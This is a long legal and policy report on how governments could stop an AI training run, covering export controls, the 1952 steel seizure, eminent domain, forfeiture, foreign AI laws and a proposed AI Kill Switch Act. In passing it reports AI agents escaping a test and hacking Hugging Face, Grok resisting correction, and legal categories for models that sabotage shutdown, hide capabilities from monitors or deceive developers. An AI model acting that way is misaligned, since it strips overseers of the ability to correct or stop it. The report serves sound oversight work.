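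SpaceX has more experience than most companies at working without foreign staff. Its rockets fall under even stricter export rules for weapons technology, so it has long restricted whom it hires. The Justice Department sued it in 2023, alleging that it went too far by turning away refugees and people with asylum, but dropped the case in 2025. If any large AI developer could move a training run to an all-American team within days, it is probably SpaceX.

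### Taking away export privileges

The department can go beyond a single product and bar a company from taking part in any exports. After a proven violation, a denial order can last for years. BIS can also issue a temporary order without a hearing, usually for 180 days, to prevent a violation it considers imminent, and can renew it. The Russian carrier Ural Airlines has been under such an order since 2022, according to Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* (2026).

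A denial order can halt a company's main operations. In April 2018 the department imposed one on ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecom equipment that had broken an earlier settlement over sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE depended on American chips and announced within a month that its main operations had ceased. The department lifted the order in July, after ZTE paid a $1 billion fine and put another $400 million in escrow.

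But ZTE was abroad, so every American chip it bought was an export. The standard wording of a denial order covers goods "exported or to be exported from the United States," so a developer in Memphis that buys its chips domestically would still be free to run them and, most likely, to buy more from American sellers.

A denial order would bar SpaceX from shipping Starlink equipment to customers abroad, which might well make the company willing to negotiate over a training run. But officials would first need an export violation, or evidence that one was about to happen, and SpaceX would argue that they had invented one as a pretext for acting against Grok. A developer that sells only to Americans would have little to lose from such an order.

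### Seizing smuggled chips

Export law does let the government seize AI chips that are being smuggled. In December 2025, prosecutors announced Operation Gatekeeper, a case against a network that was sending advanced Nvidia chips to China. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, they had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash, a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty, and two other businessmen were in custody. In a later letter, members of Congress put the trade at $160 million or more in H100 and H200 chips, so the seizures, including the cash, came to roughly a third of that value.

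The cases have grown since then. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people over what the Justice Department called a systematic scheme to divert "massive quantities" of AI servers to China. In October they accused the owner of a California technology company of helping smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers there, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

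How strictly the government enforces export law depends partly on the Commerce Department's leaders. In December 2026 insiders accused Lutnick and his deputies of impeding investigations into Nvidia chip smuggling, and one said cases "died inside Commerce," according to CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026). If that is true, the official who took Fable offline within a day was at the same time holding back ordinary enforcement, and a developer on good terms with him would have less to fear from export law than one on bad terms.

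### Chips that never leave the country

None of this gives the government a claim to the chips at Colossus 2. Bringing foreign-made chips into the United States is an import, and selling them to a company in Memphis that installs them there is not an export. Letting a foreign engineer use them is not a deemed export, because that rule covers technology and source code, not machines. Quartz (2026) reports that, according to a BIS spokesperson, the license requirement for China-headquartered firms applies to destinations outside the United States.

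Even abroad, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has been reluctant to make operators turn off chips that are already running. In May 2026, it issued guidance telling genuine data center operators that they didn't have to stop using those chips for the time being, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). BIS was stricter in November. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires overseas data centers that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies to get a license within 90 days. Those that don't risk losing future chip shipments, which would limit their growth but wouldn't stop their current computing.

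The November rule doesn't cover a data center in the United States that rents computing power to the same Chinese companies over the internet, because the chips stay in the country. The Remote Access Security Act might cover such rentals, but it still wouldn't apply to a developer that trains its models on its own chips.

Export law could be more useful for keeping a project from moving abroad after another legal power has halted it. If a judge ordered SpaceX to end a training run in Memphis, the company could send the latest checkpoint to a data center in another country and resume there. A letter requiring a license to export those weights would have a much stronger legal basis than the one about Fable, and violating it could bring a prison sentence in addition to any penalty for contempt.

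The government might need a second letter for the chips. The November rule requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but it exempts companies headquartered in the United States if they report their activities. SpaceX could probably ship part of its cluster to Malaysia and start again there unless it received a letter covering the chips.

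## Can the government seize a data center?

Every power covered so far leaves the machines with their owner, whose staff still have to carry out the order. Government agents who controlled the building or the chips would depend much less on the staff. But the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman after he seized the steel industry on his own authority in 1952, and Congress had weapons factories in mind when it wrote most of the seizure laws still in force.

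### Truman takes the steel mills

In late 1951 the steelworkers' union and the steel companies couldn't agree on a new contract. Federal mediators and a wage board failed to settle the dispute, and the union called a national strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9, 1952. American troops were fighting in Korea, and President Truman believed a stoppage would endanger them. A few hours before the strike was due to start, he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running.

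The companies obeyed under protest and sued. On the first day, one federal judge refused to intervene. On April 30, another ordered Sawyer to give up the mills, but an appeals court suspended that order within hours. On June 2, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952).

The courts ruled quickly, but Truman's order seizing the steel mills still stood for 55 days. An equally unlawful seizure of Colossus 2 could interrupt a training run for almost eight weeks. A judge would probably step in sooner today, because SpaceX could cite the steel companies' case as precedent.

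### Why Congress's refusal decided the case

Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that a president's power to take property must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Two statutes allowed seizures, but the government admitted that it hadn't met their conditions. It called the procedure in one of them, the Defense Production Act, "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming." Its lawyers relied instead on the president's general executive power and his role as commander in chief. Black held that neither let him take private property to keep a labor dispute from stopping production.

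Justice Felix Frankfurter noted that Congress had authorized seizures at least 16 times since 1916, always with limits, such as an expiry date or a requirement that the country be at war. In 1947, while writing a law on strikes, Congress considered giving the president a general power to seize plants in an emergency. The House voted the idea down by more than three to one. Frankfurter thought this rejection was as clear as a written ban.

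Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become the standard test. He sorted presidential actions by what Congress had done beforehand:

- If Congress has authorized the action, the president's power is at its greatest, and a challenger will rarely win.
- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight," where the outcome may depend on events more than on legal theory.
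- If the action goes against the will of Congress, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb." He wins only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress can't take away.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group because Congress had already provided ways to deal with such a crisis, including court proceedings to acquire a plant, and Truman had used none of them.

A seizure of Colossus 2 would be harder to classify. Congress has never voted on whether a president may seize a data center, so the government would argue that the seizure falls in the zone of twilight. SpaceX would reply that Congress once gave presidents a broad power to requisition property, let it expire, and kept only narrower ones. SpaceX probably has the better argument, although letting a power lapse is weaker evidence that Congress opposes it than voting down a proposal to create one.

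The government would have two possible arguments for a seizure. Frankfurter left open whether a president could seize property for a short, fixed period that ended automatically unless Congress approved. A president could try taking a cluster for ten days while asking Congress for a law. Jackson also said he would allow the president the "widest latitude" in using force against the outside world. If a foreign government had taken control of a cluster and was using it to attack the United States, a seizure would look more like defense than law enforcement. Nobody has tested either argument in a case about computers.

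Soldiers probably wouldn't carry out an ordinary seizure. FBI agents or federal marshals would be more likely to do it. As Jackson noted, Congress has forbidden presidents to use the army to enforce general laws unless a statute or the Constitution expressly allows it.

### Laws for seizing factories

The Defense Production Act of 1950 originally came closest to a general power of seizure. Its Title II let the president requisition equipment needed immediately for national defense, if he had exhausted other ways of getting it on fair terms. AI servers are equipment in any ordinary sense. But according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let Title II expire when it first renewed the Act in 1953. Baker (2021) objects in *A DPA for the 21st Century* that people still think of the Act as a law for taking over industries. The Act's remaining provisions let the president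 direct a company's work but not take its property.

Three other statutes still allow seizure.

| Statute | When it applies | What has to happen first | What the president can take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title 10, section 4882 | War, or when war is imminent | The owner refuses a government order, or refuses to supply it at a reasonable price | A plant that makes arms or necessary military supplies, or could readily be converted to make them |
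| Selective Service Act, now Title 50, section 3816 | Any time | The owner refuses or fails to fill an order for articles that Congress has authorized for the armed forces or the atomic energy program | Any plant, mine or other facility belonging to that owner |
| A 1917 law, now Title 50, section 82 | War | Nothing | Any factory, or part of one |

The 1917 law fits a data center best. Title 50 of the U.S. Code defines a factory to include a building used for "any process," which could plausibly cover computing. Because the president can take part of a factory, he could in theory take the chips that train Grok and leave the ones Anthropic rents.

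But this law applies only "in time of war," and Congress hasn't declared war since 1942. The government could argue that a military campaign such as Operation Epic Fury counts. Jackson anticipated that kind of argument in 1952 and found it alarming that a president might expand his control over the country's internal affairs by sending troops abroad on his own authority. The president would also have to approve the seizure himself, because the 1991 executive order that lets cabinet members place orders under these laws doesn't let them take property.

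Under the other two statutes, the owner can usually prevent a seizure by filling the government's order. The U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization* section allows officials to take a plant only after the owner refuses an order. Both statutes cover products, materials or articles, while the Defense Production Act expressly covers services. SpaceX would argue that running computations for a customer is a service. Officials could try ordering a custom military model instead, since a file of weights looks more like a product.

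Section 3816 of the U.S. Code, *Utilization of industry*, is the only one of the three that works in peacetime. But it requires officials to notify the armed services committees of any order over $25 million, then wait until Congress has been in session for 60 days. At the full-delivery price, $25 million would buy about six hours of the capacity Anthropic rents from SpaceX. Officials could place a smaller order without waiting and seize the site if SpaceX refused, but SpaceX would presumably fill the order. After a seizure, the government must operate the plant to produce what it ordered, and nothing in the section lets it take a plant to leave it idle.

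Disputes over this sort of wording can outlast the emergency. In December 1944 the government seized stores and warehouses belonging to Montgomery Ward, a retailer that had defied the wartime labor board. A federal judge ruled that selling goods wasn't "production," so the seizure law didn't apply. An appeals court disagreed the following June. The Army had returned the stores by the time the case reached the Supreme Court, so the justices dismissed it as moot.

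### Can the government condemn the site?

Eminent domain is the government's power to take private property for public use if it pays the owner, through a legal process called condemnation. Under the U.S. Code's *Acquisition by condemnation* (2023), an official who already has authority to acquire land for a public use can ask the Justice Department to bring a condemnation case, which the department must start within 30 days.

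The government can take ownership much faster under the Declaration of Taking Act. The government files a declaration that identifies the land, the public use, the official's legal authority and the estimated price, then deposits that sum with the court. Title passes at once, and an appeal doesn't delay it. The judge sets the date by which the owner has to leave.

The government could own the land under Colossus 2 on the day it filed for condemnation, if it had the money and the authority. No agency has billions of dollars set aside for buying data centers. The military's main condemnation statute covers sites such as forts, training camps and munitions plants, and government lawyers would struggle to fit a commercial AI cluster into that list.

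The Act also covers only land and interests in land. SpaceX would argue that its servers are movable property, since staff can unplug a rack and wheel it out. If a judge agreed, the government would own the building but not the servers, which SpaceX would have to house elsewhere.

Congress could avoid these problems by passing a law for the particular site. Justice William O. Douglas wrote in the steel case that he had no doubt the government could condemn a whole industry to promote industrial peace, and preventing a disaster seems at least as good a public purpose. Congress did something similar in 1978 to protect trees, when it enlarged Redwood National Park in California. The law transferred the timber companies' land to the government on the day it took effect, which ended their logging there, and the courts spent years working out the price of the land.

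Cities and states have eminent domain too. In August 2026 Nashville's council voted 27 to 5 to let the city take the site of a planned data center near its zoo, according to CoStar News' *Nashville council approves eminent domain action to halt data center project* (2026). The developer had bought the land for $23 million, according to NewsChannel 5's *The data center debate isn't over*. The vote only gives the city an option, and the local public radio station WPLN warned of "a long road ahead." Nashville must still get an appraisal, wait three weeks, and prove a public need in court, as TechRadar's *Nashville will use 'eminent domain' to block a $700 million data center* explains.

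Nashville could consider eminent domain because the developer hadn't built anything yet. Once a site is full of AI chips, almost no city could afford it. *Power companies are using eminent domain to seize land for data centers* (Walayat, 2026) describes how eminent domain can also help data centers.

### Search warrants and forfeiture

Federal agents routinely seize property without an emergency, a special act of Congress, or payment to the owner. To take servers, an agent swears to a magistrate judge that there is probable cause to believe someone has committed a crime and that the servers contain evidence of it or were used to commit it. The judge hears only the government's side and can sign a warrant within hours. Prosecutors already seize AI chips from smugglers this way.

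A warrant is the fastest way into a privately owned data center, but only if there is a crime to investigate, and training a dangerous model isn't a crime. If AI agents from a training run had repeatedly broken into outside computers and managers had let the run continue, the FBI would have a good basis for a warrant.

The warrant has to describe what the agents may take, and investigators usually want data more than hardware. When the Justice Department shut down the file-sharing site Megaupload in 2012, the FBI copied what it needed and left more than a thousand servers with the company that hosted them. The host said that storing them cost it $9,000 a day. Raids can also disrupt customers who aren't under investigation. In 2011, FBI agents investigating one customer of a hosting company in Reston, Virginia, removed several racks and knocked unrelated websites offline. Anthropic would be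 in the same position as those websites in a raid on Colossus 2.

A warrant gives the government temporary custody of the machines. To keep them, it has to win a forfeiture case, in which a court transfers property connected with a crime to the government. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows forfeiture of personal property used to commit or help with hacking. Civil forfeiture doesn't require a conviction, but prosecutors have to show that the property probably had a substantial connection to the crime.

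Forfeiture works better on chips than on buildings, because federal law generally bars the government from seizing real estate until it has won the forfeiture case. The Declaration of Taking Act, by contrast, covers the land but probably not the chips.

SpaceX would argue that nobody intended the hacking and that only the machines that ran the escaped agents were involved. It could also invoke the Constitution's ban on excessive fines. In 1998 the Supreme Court refused to let the government keep $357,144 from a man whose crime was failing to report that he was taking the money out of the country. A judge would have similar doubts about confiscating billions of dollars' worth of chips over a break-in that did modest damage. Anthropic might also be able to claim protection as an innocent owner if its contract gave it something like a lease on particular machines.

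### What would a $20 billion site cost?

When the government takes property for public use, the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay just compensation. This is normally the property's fair market value, meaning what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller.

Mississippi's governor has put xAI's investment in his state at $20 billion. Suppose a site cost that much, with $14 billion spent on chips and related equipment and $6 billion on land, buildings and power. The figures below are rough and depend on assumptions that the two sides would disagree about.

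| What the government does | What it owes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the whole site a year after it opens | Market value on the day of the taking | About $16.5 billion |
| Takes over the site for three months, then returns it | Market rent, plus some of the losses it causes | $1.3 billion to more than $9 billion |
| Forbids training there for three months | Usually nothing | Probably $0 |
| Wins a forfeiture case over the chips | Nothing | $0 |

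The first figure assumes that the chips lost a quarter of their value in the first year. SpaceX would bring experts to testify that scarcity had kept prices up. If the government deposited $12 billion and the court later awarded $16.5 billion, the government would owe the $4.5 billion difference plus interest, which at 4 percent would be $180 million for each year of delay.

The date of a taking matters because compensation is normally based on value at that date, and chips lose value quickly. In *United States v. Dow* (reproduced on FindLaw), the government entered some land in 1943 and filed its declaration of taking later. The Supreme Court held that the taking dated from the entry. If agents occupied a cluster in January and the government filed in June, SpaceX could claim January's prices. It couldn't normally claim the profits it had expected from an unfinished model.

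For temporary use, the lower figure for compensation is about $440 million a month, the rent an owner would need to recover $20 billion over five years with a 10 percent return. SpaceX would instead cite Anthropic's rent of about $3.1 billion a month as evidence of what customers actually pay. The government would answer that Anthropic is renting a different and possibly larger set of machines.

A short seizure still counts as a taking. During the Second World War the government took over coal mines to prevent a strike, and in 1951 the Supreme Court made it pay the Pewee Coal Company about $2,200 for losses caused by a wage change the government had ordered. Justice Douglas relied on that case a year later when he wrote that the government has to pay even if it holds a plant for a week.

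The government usually owes no compensation for an order that only forbids some use of a property. When it closed nonessential gold mines in 1942, their owners sued for compensation. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 1958 because officials had never occupied or used the mines. SpaceX would have a weaker claim than the mine owners if an order still let it use its cluster to serve finished models.

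### Preventing harm without paying

Governments can restrict or even destroy property to protect the public without compensating the owner, under what lawyers call the police power. In 1887 the Supreme Court ruled that Kansas owed nothing to a brewer whose building had lost most of its value when the state banned alcohol. The police power belongs to the states, but Congress can pass similar laws under its powers over interstate commerce and defense.

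During the Second World War, the US Army destroyed oil companies' storage terminals in Manila as Japanese troops approached. The government paid for the fuel and equipment its forces had used, but in 1952 the Supreme Court held that it owed nothing for the terminals. An official who switched off a data center's machines to stop a dangerous AI run would be in a similar legal position. If the Pentagon then ran its own simulations on the machines, SpaceX would have a strong claim for rent.

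The Supreme Court limited the police power in 1992, when it held that a government that removes all economic value from land must normally pay the owner, unless the owner never had a right to use the land in the forbidden way. That rule gives less protection to owners of movable property, such as chips. But in 2015, in a case about farmers required to hand over part of their raisin crop, the Court held that the government must pay when it physically takes movable property. Officials therefore couldn't keep SpaceX's chips without paying just by calling the cluster dangerous; they would need to win a forfeiture case.

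These rules make a ban on training much cheaper for the government than a takeover. They also affect how SpaceX could fight a takeover. If Congress has authorized a taking, judges usually let it go ahead and decide the price later. If it hasn't, the owner may have no claim for payment. In a footnote in the steel seizure case, Justice Douglas quoted an earlier ruling that the government is liable only if Congress, or someone it empowered, authorized the officer who took the property. That uncertainty was one reason the Court didn't make the steel companies wait for compensation, and SpaceX would use it to ask for an immediate injunction.

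The government can also gain influence over a company by buying shares in it. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, counts 40 companies in which Washington now owns shares and describes the stakes as bids for control. Wu (2026), in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, asks which forms of government ownership in AI companies would strengthen public oversight. But a minority stake wouldn't let officials stop a training run if the people who control the company objected.

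### Who would run the cluster?

Truman's seizure of the steel mills barely changed who ran them. Commerce Secretary Sawyer told each company's president to stay on as operating manager for the United States. The companies kept collecting and spending money in their own names, their contracts stayed in force, and they could still pay dividends. Truman's order also let Sawyer set the terms of employment. The union had reason to cooperate, because the government was more likely than the companies to grant a raise.

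A president could do most of this at Colossus 2. SpaceX's managers would stay, Anthropic would keep paying rent and serving Claude, and a federal official would tell the engineers to stop one computing job. That might be enough for the first few days.

Some owners resist seizure. When the government first seized Montgomery Ward, in April 1944, its chairman, Sewell Avery, wouldn't leave his office, and two soldiers carried him out. An AI developer's staff could resist more quietly by resigning, since the government can't force them to work, or by stalling when asked for passwords. Some own stock in the company, and many would want to finish the model.

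Federal agents can stop a run with little help by cutting the power, though this could damage the equipment. They need far more help to find out what the run has produced or to use the chips for defense work. Engineers at the Energy Department's national laboratories, which operate some of the world's largest supercomputers, could probably take over in time, but they would have to learn an unfamiliar system without the people who built it.

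Removing the hardware would be a big job. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips weighs about 3,000 pounds, so a cluster of 500,000 chips would fill almost 7,000 racks weighing more than 10,000 tons. The government would more likely leave the hardware in place and post guards.

### What if the weights are somewhere else?

If the government seized the cluster, SpaceX would lose computing power but keep the model, provided it had stored a recent checkpoint at another site. A finished model could be back in service on other machines, perhaps within hours. But a training run with two months left would need another cluster of similar size, and very few exist.

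A search warrant could also cover a backup copy of the weights in another US data center, if the government knew it existed. A court order could forbid the company to move or use the weights, and the Commerce Department could require a license before the company sent them abroad. A seizure would work best if agents arrived with those orders already signed.

The developer would then have to rent replacement chips to continue the run. A job that size would probably require one of the big cloud providers, which could refuse.

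## Which governments can order an AI shutdown, and what would new laws add?

Some governments outside the United States have passed laws that explicitly provide for stopping AI, rather than relying on laws about pollution, electricity or trade. A bill in Congress would give American officials similar powers. Most of these rules apply to models that people can already use, and few could be used to stop a training run.

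### How often does anyone stop a harmful system?

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalog of reported AI harms and near misses. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. He set aside 80 to develop his method and had two AI systems, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. They recorded whether AI was central to the harm, whether someone could have stopped the system, and what, if anything, did stop it. When they disagreed, Perez decided the case himself or applied rules he had set in advance. He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

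Perez counts 972 of those incidents, about 80 percent, as ones in which nothing stopped the system. He doesn't count shutdowns that came after the harm was over. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a Silicon Valley mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, which was too late to count as a stop.

Among the cases that agencies and courts did not stop, companies withdrew their own systems in 76, and platforms or cloud providers cut off systems in 34. A developer that owns its data center avoids that second kind of stop. Automatic cutoffs inside the system, the closest thing to a real kill switch, account for only 32 cases.

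Perez also asked what was missing when a stop was possible but nobody was in a position to carry it out. In 506 of 632 such cases it was legal authority, and in the rest it was technology. This supports his argument for new laws, but it depends heavily on how he treats deepfakes, because his rules automatically classed harm from AI-generated content on platforms as a legal gap. But for systems that act on their own, such as vehicles, robots and software agents, the technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases, so a law that only gave an official the authority to stop such a system might achieve little.

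These numbers are less reliable than they look. The two AI systems agreed in 80 percent of cases on what stopped the harm, but in only 60 percent on whether a stop was feasible. When Perez rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases on which they had agreed, he changed five. The database also contains only incidents that became public, so it probably misses many systems that someone stopped before they did harm. Only two of the 1,213 cases involved a system that resisted being stopped. One was Grok, which in 2025 kept adding claims about South Africa to unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

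### Seven binding rules out of forty

Perez compared forty AI governance instruments, including laws, technical standards and company policies. He found seven with a binding rule that lets an official order a halt, makes a company carry one out, or requires that a system can be halted. They are the EU AI Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean laws, a Vietnamese law and California's AI Transparency Act.

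The forty include 13 state laws on companion chatbots, which deal mainly with users in distress, and 12 international agreements, technical standards and corporate policies, most of which aren't binding. Seven of the remaining 15 have a binding rule. The scope of those seven rules is the stronger evidence for Perez's view that the law is thin. California's, for example, requires a company to revoke a customer's license if the customer has altered a system so that it can't label its output as AI-made.

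None of the forty gives anyone power over servers, chips or electricity supply. The survey leaves out laws that weren't written for AI, so a government could have strong emergency powers that don't appear in it.

### The European Union

The European Commission can tell the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is the only binding provision in Perez's survey that applies to the underlying model and not just to a system or service built on it.

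The AI Act generally doesn't cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission could force Grok off the European market, but SpaceX could keep training its successor in Memphis. The Act would probably allow that training to continue even if the cluster were in Europe.

The AI Act's better-known requirement is that companies that make high-risk systems include a stop button. The people who oversee the system can press the button, but no public authority has power over it. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including this one, to December 2027 and August 2028.

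### Korea, Vietnam and China

South Korea has the broadest wording. Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency request an "emergency shutdown" if necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company has to comply unless it has good cause not to. The request can go to anyone who develops or uses the technology, as well as companies that offer services, so it could plausibly cover a training run in a developer's own building.

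Korea's older emergency power would be hard to use to halt AI training, because a model in training rarely poses an imminent threat to life unless it has escaped or someone has connected it to dangerous equipment. The science minister can recommend, but not require, that companies build a shutdown mechanism, and Perez doubts that a power spread across the whole government would work in an emergency. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, funds research into how to carry out such a shutdown. It also lets the minister order a company to stop violating its safety duties, but only after an investigation.

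Vietnam's AI law, which took effect in March 2026, requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. State agencies can also require a suspension. The law refers to developers, but it is unclear whether an incident during training would count.

China regulates AI services more than AI models. Under its 2023 rules on generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it. Regulators can suspend the service if the provider won't correct the problem or the circumstances are serious. These rules don't apply to companies that develop models without offering them to the public. Newer rules on humanlike chatbots, in force since July 2026, require providers to limit or stop the service if they discover a major security threat.

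These texts probably understate what Beijing can do. In July 2021 regulators ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing company Didi's app, days after its shares began trading in New York. If Beijing informally asked a Chinese developer to pause a training run, the developer would have strong reasons to agree.

### Britain's emergency regulations

The United Kingdom had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, according to Perez, but a general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, could apply to a data center. The Act lets the government make temporary regulations if an emergency has happened or is about to happen. These regulations can prohibit specified activities and allow officials to requisition or confiscate property, with or without compensation.

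The emergency must threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or, in the case of war or terrorism, national security. This would easily cover an AI system that was disabling hospitals, but not a model that officials thought might become dangerous in six months. The government must also show that its existing powers are inadequate, and the regulations lapse unless Parliament approves them within seven days of receiving them. They can last at most 30 days, although the government can make new ones. No government used this power in the Act's first two decades.

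The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, covered large data centers and would have let ministers give regulated companies binding directions on national-security grounds. Ministers designed the bill for cyberattacks and similar threats to computer networks. They could probably use this power against a system that was hacking other networks, but using it to stop an ordinary training run would invite a legal challenge.

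| Power | Who can use it | When | Does it reach training on the developer's own hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | When the Commission considers it necessary and appropriate | No, only the model's availability on the market |
| Korea, emergency shutdown | Head of any central government agency | To prevent imminent harm to life or body | Plausibly |
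| Vietnam, AI law | State agencies | After a serious incident | Unclear |
| China, generative AI rules | Regulators | If the provider refuses corrections, or in serious circumstances | No, only the service |
| UK, Civil Contingencies Act | Government, with Parliament's approval afterwards | In an emergency, or when one is about to happen | Probably, but nobody has tried |

All these powers have geographic limits. A Korean minister could demand that SpaceX stop offering Grok in Korea, but SpaceX would not have to let Korean inspectors into its Memphis data center.

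### What American AI rules allow

President Trump's Executive Order 14,409 of June 2026 directs officials to design a voluntary framework under which companies could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. A White House official said the framework was complete by its August 1 deadline, but the government hadn't published it by August 6, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

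Officials can't use one section of the order to require licenses or preclearance for new models, but they keep the powers that other laws give them. The government used export controls against Anthropic about a week after Trump signed the order.

A second document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, followed on September 29. Trump signed it with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and called it "morally binding." It recommends internal controls and outside audits but doesn't mention halting a system.

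California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, whose current version takes effect in January 2027, require developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Neither law specifies what the authority should do next or lets a state official halt a model.

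A report could still lead to a halt under another law. For example, an attorney general who learned from a report that a model had been deceiving its developer would have much better evidence for an injunction than Florida did, because Florida relied largely on what OpenAI had published.

In 2024, California's legislature passed a broader bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of very large models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown," including of the training run. Some operators of computing clusters would have needed the same capability. Developers would also have had to state in advance when they would shut a model down, and consider whether doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. It is the only American proposal in Perez's survey that clearly covers training, but it would not have let an official order an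 immediate shutdown.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House on July 23, 2026. OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The draft on Lieu's website is dated July 13, so the breach didn't prompt the bill, though it brought the bill a lot of attention.

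The draft, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), gives the decision to the secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The secretary has to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence but doesn't need their agreement. He must first determine that one of four kinds of incident has occurred:

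- Someone or something has sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system has done something its developer or operator didn't intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- The system has hidden a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- Control has been lost, meaning that the system is pursuing a goal its developer or operator didn't intend.

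The incident must have happened outside structured testing. The secretary can act before anyone dies, because the first, third and fourth kinds of incident require no damage. But he can't act on a forecast. For example, the Act wouldn't let him withdraw a released model that is alarmingly good at designing pathogens but hasn't yet caused an incident.

The company must be able to stop the model from answering requests, end users' access to it, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down entirely. CISA would also consider milder measures when it writes the rules, such as slowing the model, limiting its computing power, disabling one capability or switching customers to an older version. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch*, describes the approach as restricting first and shutting down "only when nothing less will do." But the bill requires an order to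 be proportionate to the incident, which gives the secretary more room to begin with a shutdown than Lieu's description suggests.

After an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and usage data, warn its customers and confirm that it has complied. The government must then verify compliance by audit, inspection or other means.

A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If he doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, and would presumably ask it to suspend the order at once. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, after a hearing. That is about a fifth of the daily rent SpaceX would receive from Anthropic at full delivery. It is a more serious threat than the fines in most of the older laws, but SpaceX could still afford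 it. The attorney general could also ask a court to enforce the Act, and a company that disobeyed the court would risk being held in contempt.

CISA would have 90 days to write the rules and, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026), to decide which companies, models and incidents they cover. That would be very fast for CISA, which by the end of 2025 hadn't finished a rule on reporting cyberattacks that Congress told it to write in March 2022.

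### Would the Act cover a company's own data center?

The Act applies to the company, regardless of who owns the chips. SpaceX would have to obey an order about Grok at Colossus 2, and Anthropic would have to obey one about Claude in the same buildings.

The company must operate a system whose development used more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices, offer that system to others, and, together with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A developer that trains a very large model in its own data center and keeps it for itself would therefore be exempt.

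The Act might not apply to a new model at a company that already sells an older one. It also doesn't list stopping a training run among the measures a company must be able to carry out. The government could argue that an emergency order can require other measures, because the order "may include" the listed ones. That argument is reasonable if the company is retraining a model that has already caused an incident, but much weaker if nobody outside the company has used the model.

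The Hugging Face breach shows why the bill could be hard to apply. The breach began in a test that used a model OpenAI hadn't released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment," so government lawyers could argue that the testing exemption ended when the agents escaped. They would still have to explain how an unreleased model counts as one offered to others.

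The June dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 wouldn't obviously qualify either, because the model hadn't escaped anyone's control or caused deaths or large losses. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) nevertheless says the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents."

The thresholds could also miss dangerous users of a leading model. In the Brown University scenario, the mid-sized firm wouldn't earn $500 million from the model it licensed. The original developer might, but it would have no control over the runaway agent. CISA must update the definitions every year and could lower the thresholds, but a court might object if the agency removed one altogether.

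### Supporters, critics and hijackers

Lieu mainly argues that the government shouldn't have to improvise. He calls the export directive a "blunt trade instrument" and says that in June officials had no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. He compares the Act to recalls of contaminated food and unsafe cars. He also cites a poll in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring companies to keep a shutdown capability. The AI Policy Institute, which ran the poll, advocates for AI safety rules, and the question didn't cover the bill's details.

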